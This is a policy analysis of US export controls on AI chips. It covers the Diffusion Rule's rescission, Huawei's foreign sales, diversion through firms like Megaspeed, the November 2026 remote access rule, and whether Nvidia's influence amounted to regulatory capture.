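Oracle made the boldest claims. Glueck (2024), an Oracle executive vice president, warned in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* that under the plan the United States was certain to "cede most of the world's advanced AI implementations to China". In January 2025, he wrote in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* that the rule would shrink the world chip market for American companies by 80% and "hand it to the Chinese". That figure is hard to reconcile with a rule that placed few new limits on the United States and 18 allied destinations and let most other countries keep buying up to their caps.

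Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that countries with caps would look elsewhere. He called the rule "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector" in Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, and compared the danger to the spread of Chinese 5G equipment, according to GeekWire. John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, said the government was "ceding strategic markets to our competitors", as Mobile World Live reported. In April the association asked BIS to "rethink" the rule, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

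Nvidia made a different argument. Its vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, complained in a company statement that the rule covered technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs and consumer hardware". The chips in those computers are mostly American, so his claim is about whether the technology can be controlled rather than whether foreign companies supply it. It is also irrelevant to the caps, which limited the chips needed for large clusters.

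Neither Nvidia's statement nor Glueck's January essay names a Chinese chip that a customer in the middle group could have bought instead. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* concluded that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term, because it was at least one or two generations behind. CSIS was more worried about how countries with caps would respond over the long run. The companies had a reasonable case on that point, because a government planning ten years of data centres might well want a supplier whose sales Washington could not cap, even if its chips were worse today.

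### The reversal in May 2025

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials to ignore the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with countries in the middle group, but it did not find that Huawei was already supplying those countries.

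BIS also tried to keep Huawei out of those markets. On the same day, it issued guidance that in effect barred people anywhere from using, selling, financing or servicing Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips without US permission, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably made the chips in breach of US controls. A data centre owner in Abu Dhabi who also wanted Nvidia's chips would have had to take the guidance seriously. The guidance also weakens any formal claim of foreign availability based on these Huawei chips, since the legal test requires a source outside US jurisdiction.

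### What Huawei has sold abroad

Huawei does not publish figures for its AI chip exports, and the public record for 2025 consists mostly of offers. In May, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project to install 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026, but her office withdrew the remarks the next day. Bloomberg reported in July that Huawei had offered a few thousand of its older 910B chips to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not completed a sale. Kessler told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to companies in China.

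If all 200,000 chips had been 910Cs, they would have equalled about 158,000 H200s, roughly the ordinary caps of three countries, when more than a hundred countries had caps. Independent researchers later estimated Huawei's 2025 output at about four times Kessler's figure, enough to match the caps of about 13 countries if Huawei had sold nothing in China. The Gulf states wanted more than their caps allowed, but Huawei could not have met that demand either. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.

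The evidence since then is also limited. Huawei's Korean business said in November 2025 that it would start selling AI chips in South Korea in 2026, but there is no public count of deliveries there or anywhere else outside China. Huawei was still short of chips for its Chinese customers in October 2026, so its exports are probably still small.

Even small exports of Huawei chips could matter. If the Chinese government had Huawei send 3,000 chips to each of ten countries, the shipments would use about 2% of Huawei's estimated 2026 output, and ten national projects would have engineers who knew Huawei's software. This is the best version of the 5G comparison, but it supports competing for a few prestigious projects more than it supports unlimited sales.

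### How controlled chips reached Chinese companies

Glueck had also dismissed concerns about diversion, the movement of chips to forbidden users, as "unfounded", saying that suppliers and cloud companies kept close track of the chips. But Chinese companies could get around the controls by having chips shipped through a third country, which broke US law, or by renting chips in a foreign data centre, which generally did not. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

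Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the 2026 debate, is based in Singapore and sells Chinese companies computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. US officials suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry. Megaspeed reportedly made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026), but it is unknown how many of those chips went to China.

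The largest estimate of diversion comes from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An eight-chip H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so after allowing for cooling, that is enough power for about a million H200s. Huawei's entire 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 H200s.

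Part of their evidence is a gap in trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where a server is shipped, while China records where it was made. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore counts as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and as an import from Taiwan in China's.

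This gap does not prove smuggling. The trade category includes ordinary servers that need no licence, and H200s that Nvidia sends to China legally through the United States may also count as Taiwanese. Nanos and colleagues therefore looked at prices. Servers from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers cost, so they most likely contained AI chips. But we can't tell from an average price which chips they were or whether the exporter had a licence.

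The trade figures also support only part of the total. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, that would buy about 220,000 chips. The rest of their estimate depends on earlier years, other routes and private data that outsiders cannot check. Inspections of Chinese data centres, or serial numbers from resold servers, would be stronger evidence.

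### What a smuggled chip proves

Opponents cite smuggling as proof that the controls fail. Supporters answer that Chinese companies would not pay middlemen and risk losing their supply if Huawei's chips were good enough and easy to get. Both can be right. Smuggling is evidence of poor controllability, but the smuggled chips are American, so it is not evidence of foreign availability and suggests that Chinese substitutes are too weak or too scarce.

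Smuggled chips still weaken the case for refusing legal sales. If China already has a million illegal H200s, another 100,000 legal ones add proportionally less to its computing power. But officials can't tell from the number of smuggled chips alone whether to drop the control or enforce it better. They would also need to know what enforcement costs and how many more chips Chinese buyers would have bought without the control. Smugglers' markup over Nvidia's price would help them judge the latter, since a small markup would mean the control was barely limiting supply.

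Diversion also distorts the debate over third countries. When a Malaysian company buys Nvidia chips and rents them to a Chinese one, the sale looks like Malaysian demand. An exporter may then warn that if sales to Malaysia are controlled, US chipmakers will lose a neutral market to Huawei, even though the customer using the chips is in China. Officials should check who used the computing power before accepting such a claim.

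### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It requires licences to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion unusually high. Exports of such chips to Gulf states such as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia have required licences since 2023. The new requirement exempts chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States if the exporter reports the sales.

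That exemption changes the argument about Huawei, because an American cloud company can still open a data centre in Malaysia and rent Nvidia chips to local customers, who then have an alternative to Huawei. Local data centre companies bear most of the burden, and Oracle and Microsoft, two of the loudest critics in 2025, may even gain business from them. The exemption does less for governments that want to own their computing power and keep it out of American control, and these governments are Huawei's most likely customers.

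The rule also requires a licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The limit is 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Dividing this by one chip's TPP rating gives the number of chips a data centre can provide to these companies before a licence is required. BIS reviews applications case by case.

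| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 |

A cluster of 757 H200s is tiny next to those that train leading models. Running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, it would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It could still do useful work. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on chips with the same processing speed, and 757 H200s would take about five months to match that. A Chinese company could also rent from several data centres. BIS adds their computing power together only if they share work and data as a single system.

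The licence requirement also covers a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips. Data centres already above the limit on November 19 have 90 days to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt, so a Chinese online retailer can keep renting chips for that purpose. BIS also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the caps and the control on model weights.

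### First responses

BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments, but is accepting them until January 19, 2027. The earliest reported reactions came from companies' sales and legal departments. Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, according to a Korean report that Nanos and colleagues cite. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Some data centre owners with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans. Singapore's government said it was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

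None of these reactions was a new claim about foreign availability. The closest was Jensen Huang's December testimony, which contained no figures for Huawei's sales in the five countries. Companies that want to make such a claim by January could confidentially give BIS the names of customers who received a Huawei offer, along with the model, price, quantity and delivery date.

Congress may go further than BIS's rule. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access itself. BIS's rule works indirectly, by attaching conditions to the chips a data centre receives, and Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. A statute would give BIS clearer legal authority. It could also cover data centres inside the United States, which Chinese companies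 can still build and use from abroad because no chip has to be exported, according to Nanos and colleagues.

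## How chipmakers' evidence reaches officials, and when influence becomes capture

Much of what officials know about chips, customers and foreign rivals comes from companies such as Nvidia that want to sell more chips. Relying on these companies is not improper in itself. Influence becomes regulatory capture only when an industry, by its own efforts, turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. By late 2026 Nvidia had clearly influenced US chip policy, but the public evidence does not show that the company had captured it.

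### From Stigler's theory to a stricter test

The economist George Stigler set out the modern theory of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries usually seek regulation and that governments design it mainly for the industries' benefit. A government can help an industry by paying subsidies, keeping out new competitors or hindering substitute products. A few firms that expect large gains will pay for lobbying and campaigns, while the millions of people who bear the cost each lose too little to organise. Stigler tested this on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railways. States with many farm trucks allowed heavier loads, and so did states where railways carried freight over long distances and faced less competition from trucks.

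This theory fits export controls poorly, because chipmakers mostly want fewer of them. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, uses the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which an industry weakens regulation instead of acquiring it. A bigger problem is that an industry's gain does not by itself show capture. An exporter with a sound claim of foreign availability also gains from decontrol, and officials who accept that claim are doing their job.

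Carpenter and the historian David Moss proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They reserve the word for regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs away from the public interest. Anyone who alleges capture has to do three things:

- say what the public interest required, in a form that evidence could disprove
- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted
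- show that the industry sought the change and did enough to have plausibly caused it

### Why officials need company information

Although officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can read a chip's published specifications, they usually can't see which orders a company lost, what price a rival offered or what the customer bought instead. Intelligence agencies, customs records and licence applications fill some of the gaps. But BIS's budget in fiscal year 2024 was about $191 million, less than Nvidia's revenue for four hours at its autumn 2026 rate.

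Companies don't always know the answers either, or admit them. In May 2025 Huang told reporters there was no evidence that any AI chips had been diverted. On December 1, 2026, he agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned him (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). An official who had relied on the earlier denial would have underestimated the problem.

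That denial may have reflected poor checking more than concealment. Huang had named Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, as the person in charge of export compliance, but Teter told lawmakers the next day that it wasn't really him, Meeks said in *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026). Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, thought Nvidia probably had the controls of a video game chip company. On November 30, the day before Huang's interview, Nvidia had announced that its monitoring software would cover more than 100,000 chips already in data centres, EconoTimes reported. Officials could learn a lot from the software's data, but they would have to get it from Nvidia.

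### Committees, comments and trade associations

The most formal channel is the technical advisory committee. Under export regulations, these committees advise on the worldwide availability of products, including their quantity and quality. Industry members hold security clearances, so officials can discuss facts with them that they could not raise in public. BIS published no committee certification of foreign availability for Huawei's chips before it eased the policy on Nvidia's H200.

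Written comments are easier for outsiders to check, because BIS publishes them and rivals or researchers can reply. But companies may keep commercial details confidential, and these are often what would prove a lost sale. BIS did not invite comments before issuing either of its two main chip rules of 2026.

Trade associations let a company complain without exposing its own customers or plans. Because their wording has to suit all their members, they tend to issue general warnings, such as the Semiconductor Industry Association's request in April 2025 that BIS rethink the AI Diffusion Rule. SEMI's 2014 claim about Chinese etching tools shows that an association can be more specific when a legal procedure requires evidence.

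In August 2025 Reuters reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told staff to limit their contact with companies and log meetings in a spreadsheet. These limits may protect staff from pressure, but they also make it harder for staff to consult company engineers, and they make access to cabinet members and the President more valuable to the few companies that have it.

### Lobbying money and access to the President

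Nvidia disclosed spending about $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and roughly $5 million in 2025. The increase coincided with disputes over the Diffusion Rule and the H20 and H200 chips, but the totals cover other subjects too and don't show which arguments worked. They also don't measure the value of having a chief executive who can speak to the President directly.

The table sets Huang's reported contacts and requests in 2025 beside what the administration did next.

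| 2025 | Contact or request | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April | Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club | The administration required licences for the H20 |
| July | Huang met Trump at the White House | The administration agreed to license H20 sales |
| October | Nvidia sought permission to sell a Blackwell chip to China | Trump kept the ban after senior advisers objected |
| December | Huang met Trump and Republican senators in Washington | Trump announced H200 sales within days |

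Nvidia got what it wanted twice and failed twice, so access didn't guarantee success. The timing of the two successes doesn't prove that the meetings caused them, since Trump and Huang could have met because a decision was already close.

Nvidia also gave money to the President's project to build a new White House ballroom. According to Meeks, Huang testified that the administration had solicited donations for it, and Nvidia gave shortly before the administration allowed H200 sales. If so, officials asked a company for money while they were considering its request. That would be a serious conflict of interest even if nobody promised anything in return, and Meeks did not present evidence of a promise.

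### Huang's resignation and return

*Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, after admitting to an affair. The affair was reportedly with an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, and US officials suspect the executive of spying for China. Three House committee chairmen had asked Huang to brief them the week before he resigned, and lawmakers kept pressing for answers after he left. John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, supported an investigation of Huang's potential influence on AI and chip policy. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, wanted to know whether Chinese intelligence had shaped Huang's views and, through him, US policy. Nobody has published evidence that it did, and Nvidia's commercial interest is enough to explain Huang's arguments for selling to China.

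On November 17 Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls. The committee has three directors, meets at least quarterly and can hire outside experts. Nvidia's trade compliance staff report directly to it. The committee could improve what Nvidia tells the government about its customers, but its members owe their duty to shareholders, so it is not an independent check on Nvidia's claims about Huawei.

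Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors that day that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Six days later the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him, 11 days after he had resigned. *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) cites a Semafor report that Trump had phoned into a board meeting to argue for reinstatement. A White House spokesman said Trump was "totally involved". *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that officials spent a weekend planning and gave the company assurances.

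Nvidia said input from senior levels of government had made its board confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk. Orton (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that Trump cited the attorney general as saying officials had found no evidence that Huang had broken the law. But Meeks said Huang had confirmed that nobody from the administration contacted him or Nvidia's staff for the investigation that Trump said had cleared him. Investigators can examine records without interviewing anyone, but neither Nvidia nor the White House has published the basis for the assurance.

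Capture theory describes companies pressuring governments, but in this episode the President pressured a company. Nvidia's shares rose more than 30% on the day Huang returned. A President who sees that kind of gain as his own success may favour Nvidia without any lobbying. Business Standard estimated Trump's own possible gain on Nvidia shares at up to $15 million. That would be a conflict of interest in November 2026, but it is weak evidence of one at the time of the H200 decision 11 months earlier.

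The sworn interviews left much unanswered. The 253-page record of Huang's interview contains 138 answers of "I do not recall", according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026). Lawmakers asked Teter whether Huang had wanted him to approach the government about Megaspeed as a personal favour. Teter replied that one "must consider the possibility", according to the Republican summary in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). If true, that would be improper influence, but it concerns one customer, not the H200 policy.

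### Who wrote the remote access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally drafts export rules and consults other departments. When it released the November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips, it announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS did not explain why it had included this statement.

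The administration appears to be divided over Nvidia's exports. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Gives Its Board a New Role in Security and Export Control* (2026) reports that in the same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly questioned whether Nvidia had used potentially illicit sales to raise its revenue, and Senator Maria Cantwell challenged the Commerce Department's handling of Megaspeed. A video published with CBS News' *Nvidia's board forms export oversight panel after scrutiny over China chip sales* (2026) describes Bessent as upset that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had not banned Nvidia's exports to a company linked to China.

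The White House may no longer have trusted Commerce to restrict Nvidia, or BIS may have wanted companies to blame somebody else. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* had described a small group working on the rule by late August, so the scandal did not prompt the rule, though it may have hastened publication. Whichever explanation is right, influence over one agency does not give a company control of the whole government. One drawback of the arrangement is that the Treasury has less experience than BIS in judging chips and foreign suppliers.

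### The H200 decision under the stricter test

The test starts with the public interest, which the administration had described in two ways. Its AI Action Plan treated denying adversaries advanced computing power as a matter of national security, while the January 2026 rule stressed American leadership in AI. One testable standard that combines the two is that selling H200s serves the public if the chips replace Huawei's in China instead of adding to them. The decision to allow the sales does badly by that standard because Huawei could already sell every chip it made. Officials who expect long-term dependence on American software to matter more could reject the standard, but they have not said what evidence would prove them wrong.

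Policy moved towards what Nvidia wanted when BIS replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 with case-by-case review. But the government takes a 25% cut, the rule caps volume, and Nvidia still cannot sell Blackwell chips to China. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good. By their definitions, the H200 decision would be weak capture at most.

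A single decision also doesn't show a consistent or repeated pattern. The end of the Diffusion Rule and the return of H20 sales favoured Nvidia, but the original H20 restriction, the refusal to allow Blackwell sales and the remote access rule did not.

Nvidia's efforts to influence the decision are well documented, but their effect on it is not. White House officials reportedly relied on a forecast of Huawei's output that was far too high, and the error supported Nvidia's argument. The case for capture would be much stronger if the forecast came from Nvidia and nobody checked it, and weaker if intelligence analysts produced it independently. The administration has not published the forecast or its source.

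Other evidence may be hard to recover. According to Meeks, Huang said he regularly deletes his text messages, which Meeks thinks probably included exchanges with Trump. Meeks also alleges that the administration did not carefully vet H200 licence applications, but outsiders can't check because the law keeps licence files confidential. On the public record, the H200 decision meets one requirement for capture, industry effort, and arguably a second, a shift away from the public interest. The record doesn't prove that the effort caused the shift.

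### Other explanations

Trump may have been bargaining with China. Bessent described the H20 as a negotiating chip in July 2025, and when Trump announced the H200 policy, he said he had informed Xi Jinping and Xi had responded positively. China's Commerce Ministry later complained that the remote access rule departed from a "consensus reached by the two heads of state", according to *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Both governments therefore treat chip controls as part of their wider relations. But neither has announced anything that China gave in return for the H200, and China can't have wanted the concession very much, because it then held back imports of the chip.

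Officials may also have sincerely believed that American chips would take market share from Huawei. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, made that case in detail, and a person can come to believe it without being lobbied. A sincere belief can still result from capture, though. James Kwak, a legal scholar who contributed to Carpenter and Moss's book, describes cultural capture, in which regulators adopt an industry's outlook because they share its social circles or admire its leaders. Trump appears to admire Huang, whom he calls a "National Treasure". But Kwak's idea can make any official who agrees with a company look captured, so applying it requires evidence that contact with the industry changed the official's views.

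A third explanation is that the Trump administration distrusted the controls it inherited. It announced soon after taking office that it would undo Biden's rules, and smuggling and Huawei's progress gave it reasons to think the rules were failing. This explains a general willingness to loosen controls, but not why the administration loosened them for the H200 and kept the ban on Blackwell.

These explanations are compatible with each other and with lobbying, which works best on people already inclined to agree. The refusal on Blackwell is the best evidence that Nvidia's wishes alone did not decide policy. Trade bargaining and a belief in the importance of market share explain the H200 decision at least as well as capture does.

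### Companies that gain from tight controls

Some companies have a commercial interest in keeping chips from China. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, competes with Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek. Restrictions slow those rivals and leave more chips for American buyers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in July 2026 that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. The company's disclosed lobbying spending on all subjects rose from $720,000 in 2024 to about $3 million in 2025. But Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so Anthropic has something to lose by opposing a major investor and supplier.

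Cloud companies also want chips that might otherwise go abroad. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Microsoft and Amazon supported a bill to give American customers priority over buyers in China, while Nvidia opposed it. Microsoft had criticised the Diffusion Rule earlier that year, when the rule threatened its own data centres overseas, so its position on export controls changed depending on which customers they affected.

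Officials should check these companies' claims about Chinese laboratories as carefully as Nvidia's claims about Huawei. A company's rivals can still raise facts that it would prefer not to discuss. In April 2025 Anthropic cited cases of smugglers hiding chips in fake pregnancy bumps and packing them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these as "tall tales". The anecdotes did not show how many chips reached China, but Anthropic was right that smuggling was a real problem, and according to Meeks, Huang has now accepted that some diversion took place.

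## Who should judge industry evidence

Companies on both sides of the chip debate offer evidence that suits them, so someone without a commercial stake has to check it. The Secretary of Commerce decides formal claims of foreign availability under Part 768. Since at least 1983, senators, auditors and former officials have proposed sharing that job or moving it elsewhere. The table compares seven candidates for the job.

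| Body | What it knows best | Whom it answers to | Speed | How its judgement could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce alone | Licence files and companies' confidential data | The President | Four months for a company's claim | It promotes exports and relies on exporters for facts |
| Commerce with Defense, State and Energy | Military needs, weapons and allies | The President | 90 days for a disputed licence | The President can settle the matter first |
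| A separate agency | Whatever files and staff it inherits | The President and Congress | Set by its statute | It may grow close to exporters, or defend controls out of habit |
| Advisory committee | Engineering and markets | Members' own employers | 90 days for a ruling on its certification | Exporters hold seats |
| Scientific panel | Specialist research | Its sponsor and its academy | Months to years | The sponsor chooses the question |
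| GAO, Congress's auditor | Agencies' records | Congress | Usually after the decision | Agencies can withhold papers |
| Intelligence agencies | Foreign factories and armies | The President | Days to months | Secrecy hides mistakes |

### Commerce on its own

Commerce starts with an advantage because its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already holds licence applications, export records and confidential company data. According to BIS guidance, the bureau's Office of Technology Evaluation assesses each claim of foreign availability using information from companies, advisory committees and other departments. The guidance allows five months for a company's claim, one month more than Part 768.

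But Commerce also has a duty to promote exports. The 1985 split of export licensing from the department's trade agency was meant to reduce this conflict. However, *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, a chapter of a 1987 National Academies study, still placed licensing inside that agency. Either way, both offices stayed under one Secretary. Since July 2025 the Secretary has also had orders from President Trump to promote exports of American AI systems, including the chips.

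BIS does not depend on exporters for its budget, because the law bars it from charging licence fees (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*). But the government as a whole gains from some approvals, since it takes 25% of Nvidia's H200 sales to China.

A more immediate worry is that companies can reach decision-makers informally. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story carried by Transport Topics in April 2026, cited several people who said BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had insisted on being able to veto nearly every licence. When companies complained of delays, he reportedly told them to call him. A person familiar with the bureau denied that this closer control had caused a backlog. Even if that person is right, other departments and auditors have much less to check after a phone call than when a company makes its claim in writing.

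### Could BIS assess a Chinese AI chip?

Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026). Most of the increase was for enforcement. Export Administration, the unit responsible for licensing, rule-writing and foreign availability, had 218 positions before the increase. BIS's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) lists 33 technical staff there who determine whether products in enforcement cases needed a licence. The unit also investigates whether imports of timber, copper and heavy trucks threaten national security, which is the legal basis for many of Trump's tariffs.

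Transport Topics reported that nearly a fifth of the unit's staff had left by April 2026, including the director in charge of semiconductor licensing and at least 15 licensing officers. An earlier GAO audit had found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last done bureau-wide workforce planning in 2016.

BIS asked for $450 million for fiscal year 2027. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told a House committee that $11.7 million of this, about 5% of the requested increase, would pay for 38 more engineers and technical experts. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* reports that the new staff would determine whether products needed licences and serve as technical witnesses in criminal cases, so studying foreign products would not be their main work.

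The Office of Technology Evaluation could still do part of an assessment itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS leadership and offices* says the office studies foreign availability using trade and financial data and intelligence. With these, analysts could estimate how much memory Huawei can buy and how many chips it delivers. But to learn how often a training run fails on a thousand Ascend chips, they would need a working system, engineers who know Huawei's software, and probably several months.

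BIS could pay for a CloudMatrix more easily than it could obtain one. The 384 chips in a system would cost roughly $7.7 million, or 3% of BIS's 2026 budget, but Huawei would not knowingly sell a whole system to the US government. BIS's May 2025 guidance on Ascend chips made an allowance for people who obtain a chip only to test what that individual chip can do, whereas a test of quality under Part 768 would have to cover large clusters. BIS could authorise such a test but would almost certainly have to hire somebody else to run it.

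### Review shared with Defense, State and Energy

The Defense, State and Energy Departments can review any licence application that BIS receives. If they disagree, the dispute moves up through three committees, as Fergusson and colleagues describe:

1. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If it sends no recommendation, BIS treats it as having no objection.
2. The chair of the Operating Committee, whom the Secretary of Commerce selects, decides within 14 days.
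3. A department that disagrees has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, a group of assistant secretaries, which votes within 11 days.
4. The head of a dissenting department then has five days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board. The secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decide by majority vote within 11 days. The CIA director and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on the board without a vote.
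5. Any member of the board has five days to appeal to the President, who has no deadline.

The departments must finish their part within 90 days of the application's registration, although requests for more information can pause this period. Commerce has an advantage throughout because its appointee makes the first decision and the other departments have to appeal. A department without enough chip engineers to write a reasoned objection within 30 days loses its chance to object.

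These steps apply to licences, not to findings under Part 768, where the other departments supply information but have no vote. The same-function clause in the chip rules affects how officials review a licence, so an exporter using it would go through these steps, and Defense would have a say on whether a Huawei chip does the same job as an H200. Defense is also the department best placed to estimate how many chips China's military needs, which largely decides the quantity test.

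In a 1983 report, held in the Reagan Library's *JGR/Export Administration* folder, the Senate Banking Committee complained that Commerce and Defense were analysing foreign availability in competition with each other, and urged them to run a joint database. A joint database would be sensible today too, because both departments could start from the same figures on Huawei's output.

Shared review works only if the committees meet. In a July 2026 letter, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether it still held regular meetings to settle licence disputes (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She also blamed the bureau's current leaders for slow licensing, citing a rise in the average processing time from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress* gives an average of 60 days for 2024, so most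 of the slowdown came before those leaders took office.

The committees are also little help when the President has already decided, because every department with a vote reports to him. Trump announced the H200 policy more than a month before BIS published its rule.

### The Office of Strategic Trade and later proposals

In February 1983 Senators Jake Garn, William Proxmire, Sam Nunn and 16 others introduced S. 434, a bill to move primary responsibility for export controls from the Commerce Department to a new independent agency, the Office of Strategic Trade. The bill would also have tightened national security controls. The Banking Committee merged parts of it with three other bills that May, but Congress never created the office.

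Others have revived the idea in different forms. In 2009 President Obama started a reform meant to create a single agency to license both weapons and dual-use goods. Fergusson and colleagues say it arguably did not achieve that goal. In November 2025 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed combining BIS with the Treasury's sanctions office and related parts of State and Defense.

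A separate agency would have no exports to promote, but it would need the same facts from the same companies, and its engineers might hope to work for those companies later. An agency that exists only to run controls also has a reason to doubt any evidence that a control is useless, so it might wrongly reject a claim as good as the one toolmakers made in 2014. Moving BIS's staff would disrupt a bureau that has just lost many experienced people. The better argument for a new agency is that it could bring sanctions, licensing and intelligence analysts together, but Congress could achieve some of that with a shared database and more staff.

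### Advisory committees and scientific panels

BIS's technical advisory committees have the engineers that the bureau lacks. Their industry members come from firms that make products BIS controls or proposes to control. GAO explained in 2000 that BIS tries to balance large firms against small ones. This protects small exporters from large ones but does not balance exporters against those who benefit from the controls.

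Such committees can still be right. In 1999 the one for computers reported that people were building powerful clusters from ordinary parts, and the finding was persuasive because a government laboratory confirmed it. Committees are therefore well suited to raising claims but not to deciding whether they are true. The board in the 1999 PROTECT bill would have gone further, since the Secretary would have had to approve its findings about foreign encryption.

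Companies may soon depend more on these committees. BIS staff now talk less with industry, according to *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) and *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026). In June, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) reported that a bill to reform BIS licensing provides for technical advisory committees. Congress could use the bill to reserve committee seats for university researchers and laboratory staff who do not work for exporters.

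The National Academies, a private institution that advises the government on science, can assemble a panel with fewer commercial ties. For its 1996 encryption study, 13 of the 16 committee members obtained security clearances, and the committee concluded that the public could debate encryption policy sensibly without secret information. Outsiders had reason to trust that conclusion because most of the committee's members had seen the secret information. But the committee published the study two and a half years after Congress asked for it in November 1993. A panel that took that long to study the H20 would have reported after Nvidia had stopped selling the chip.

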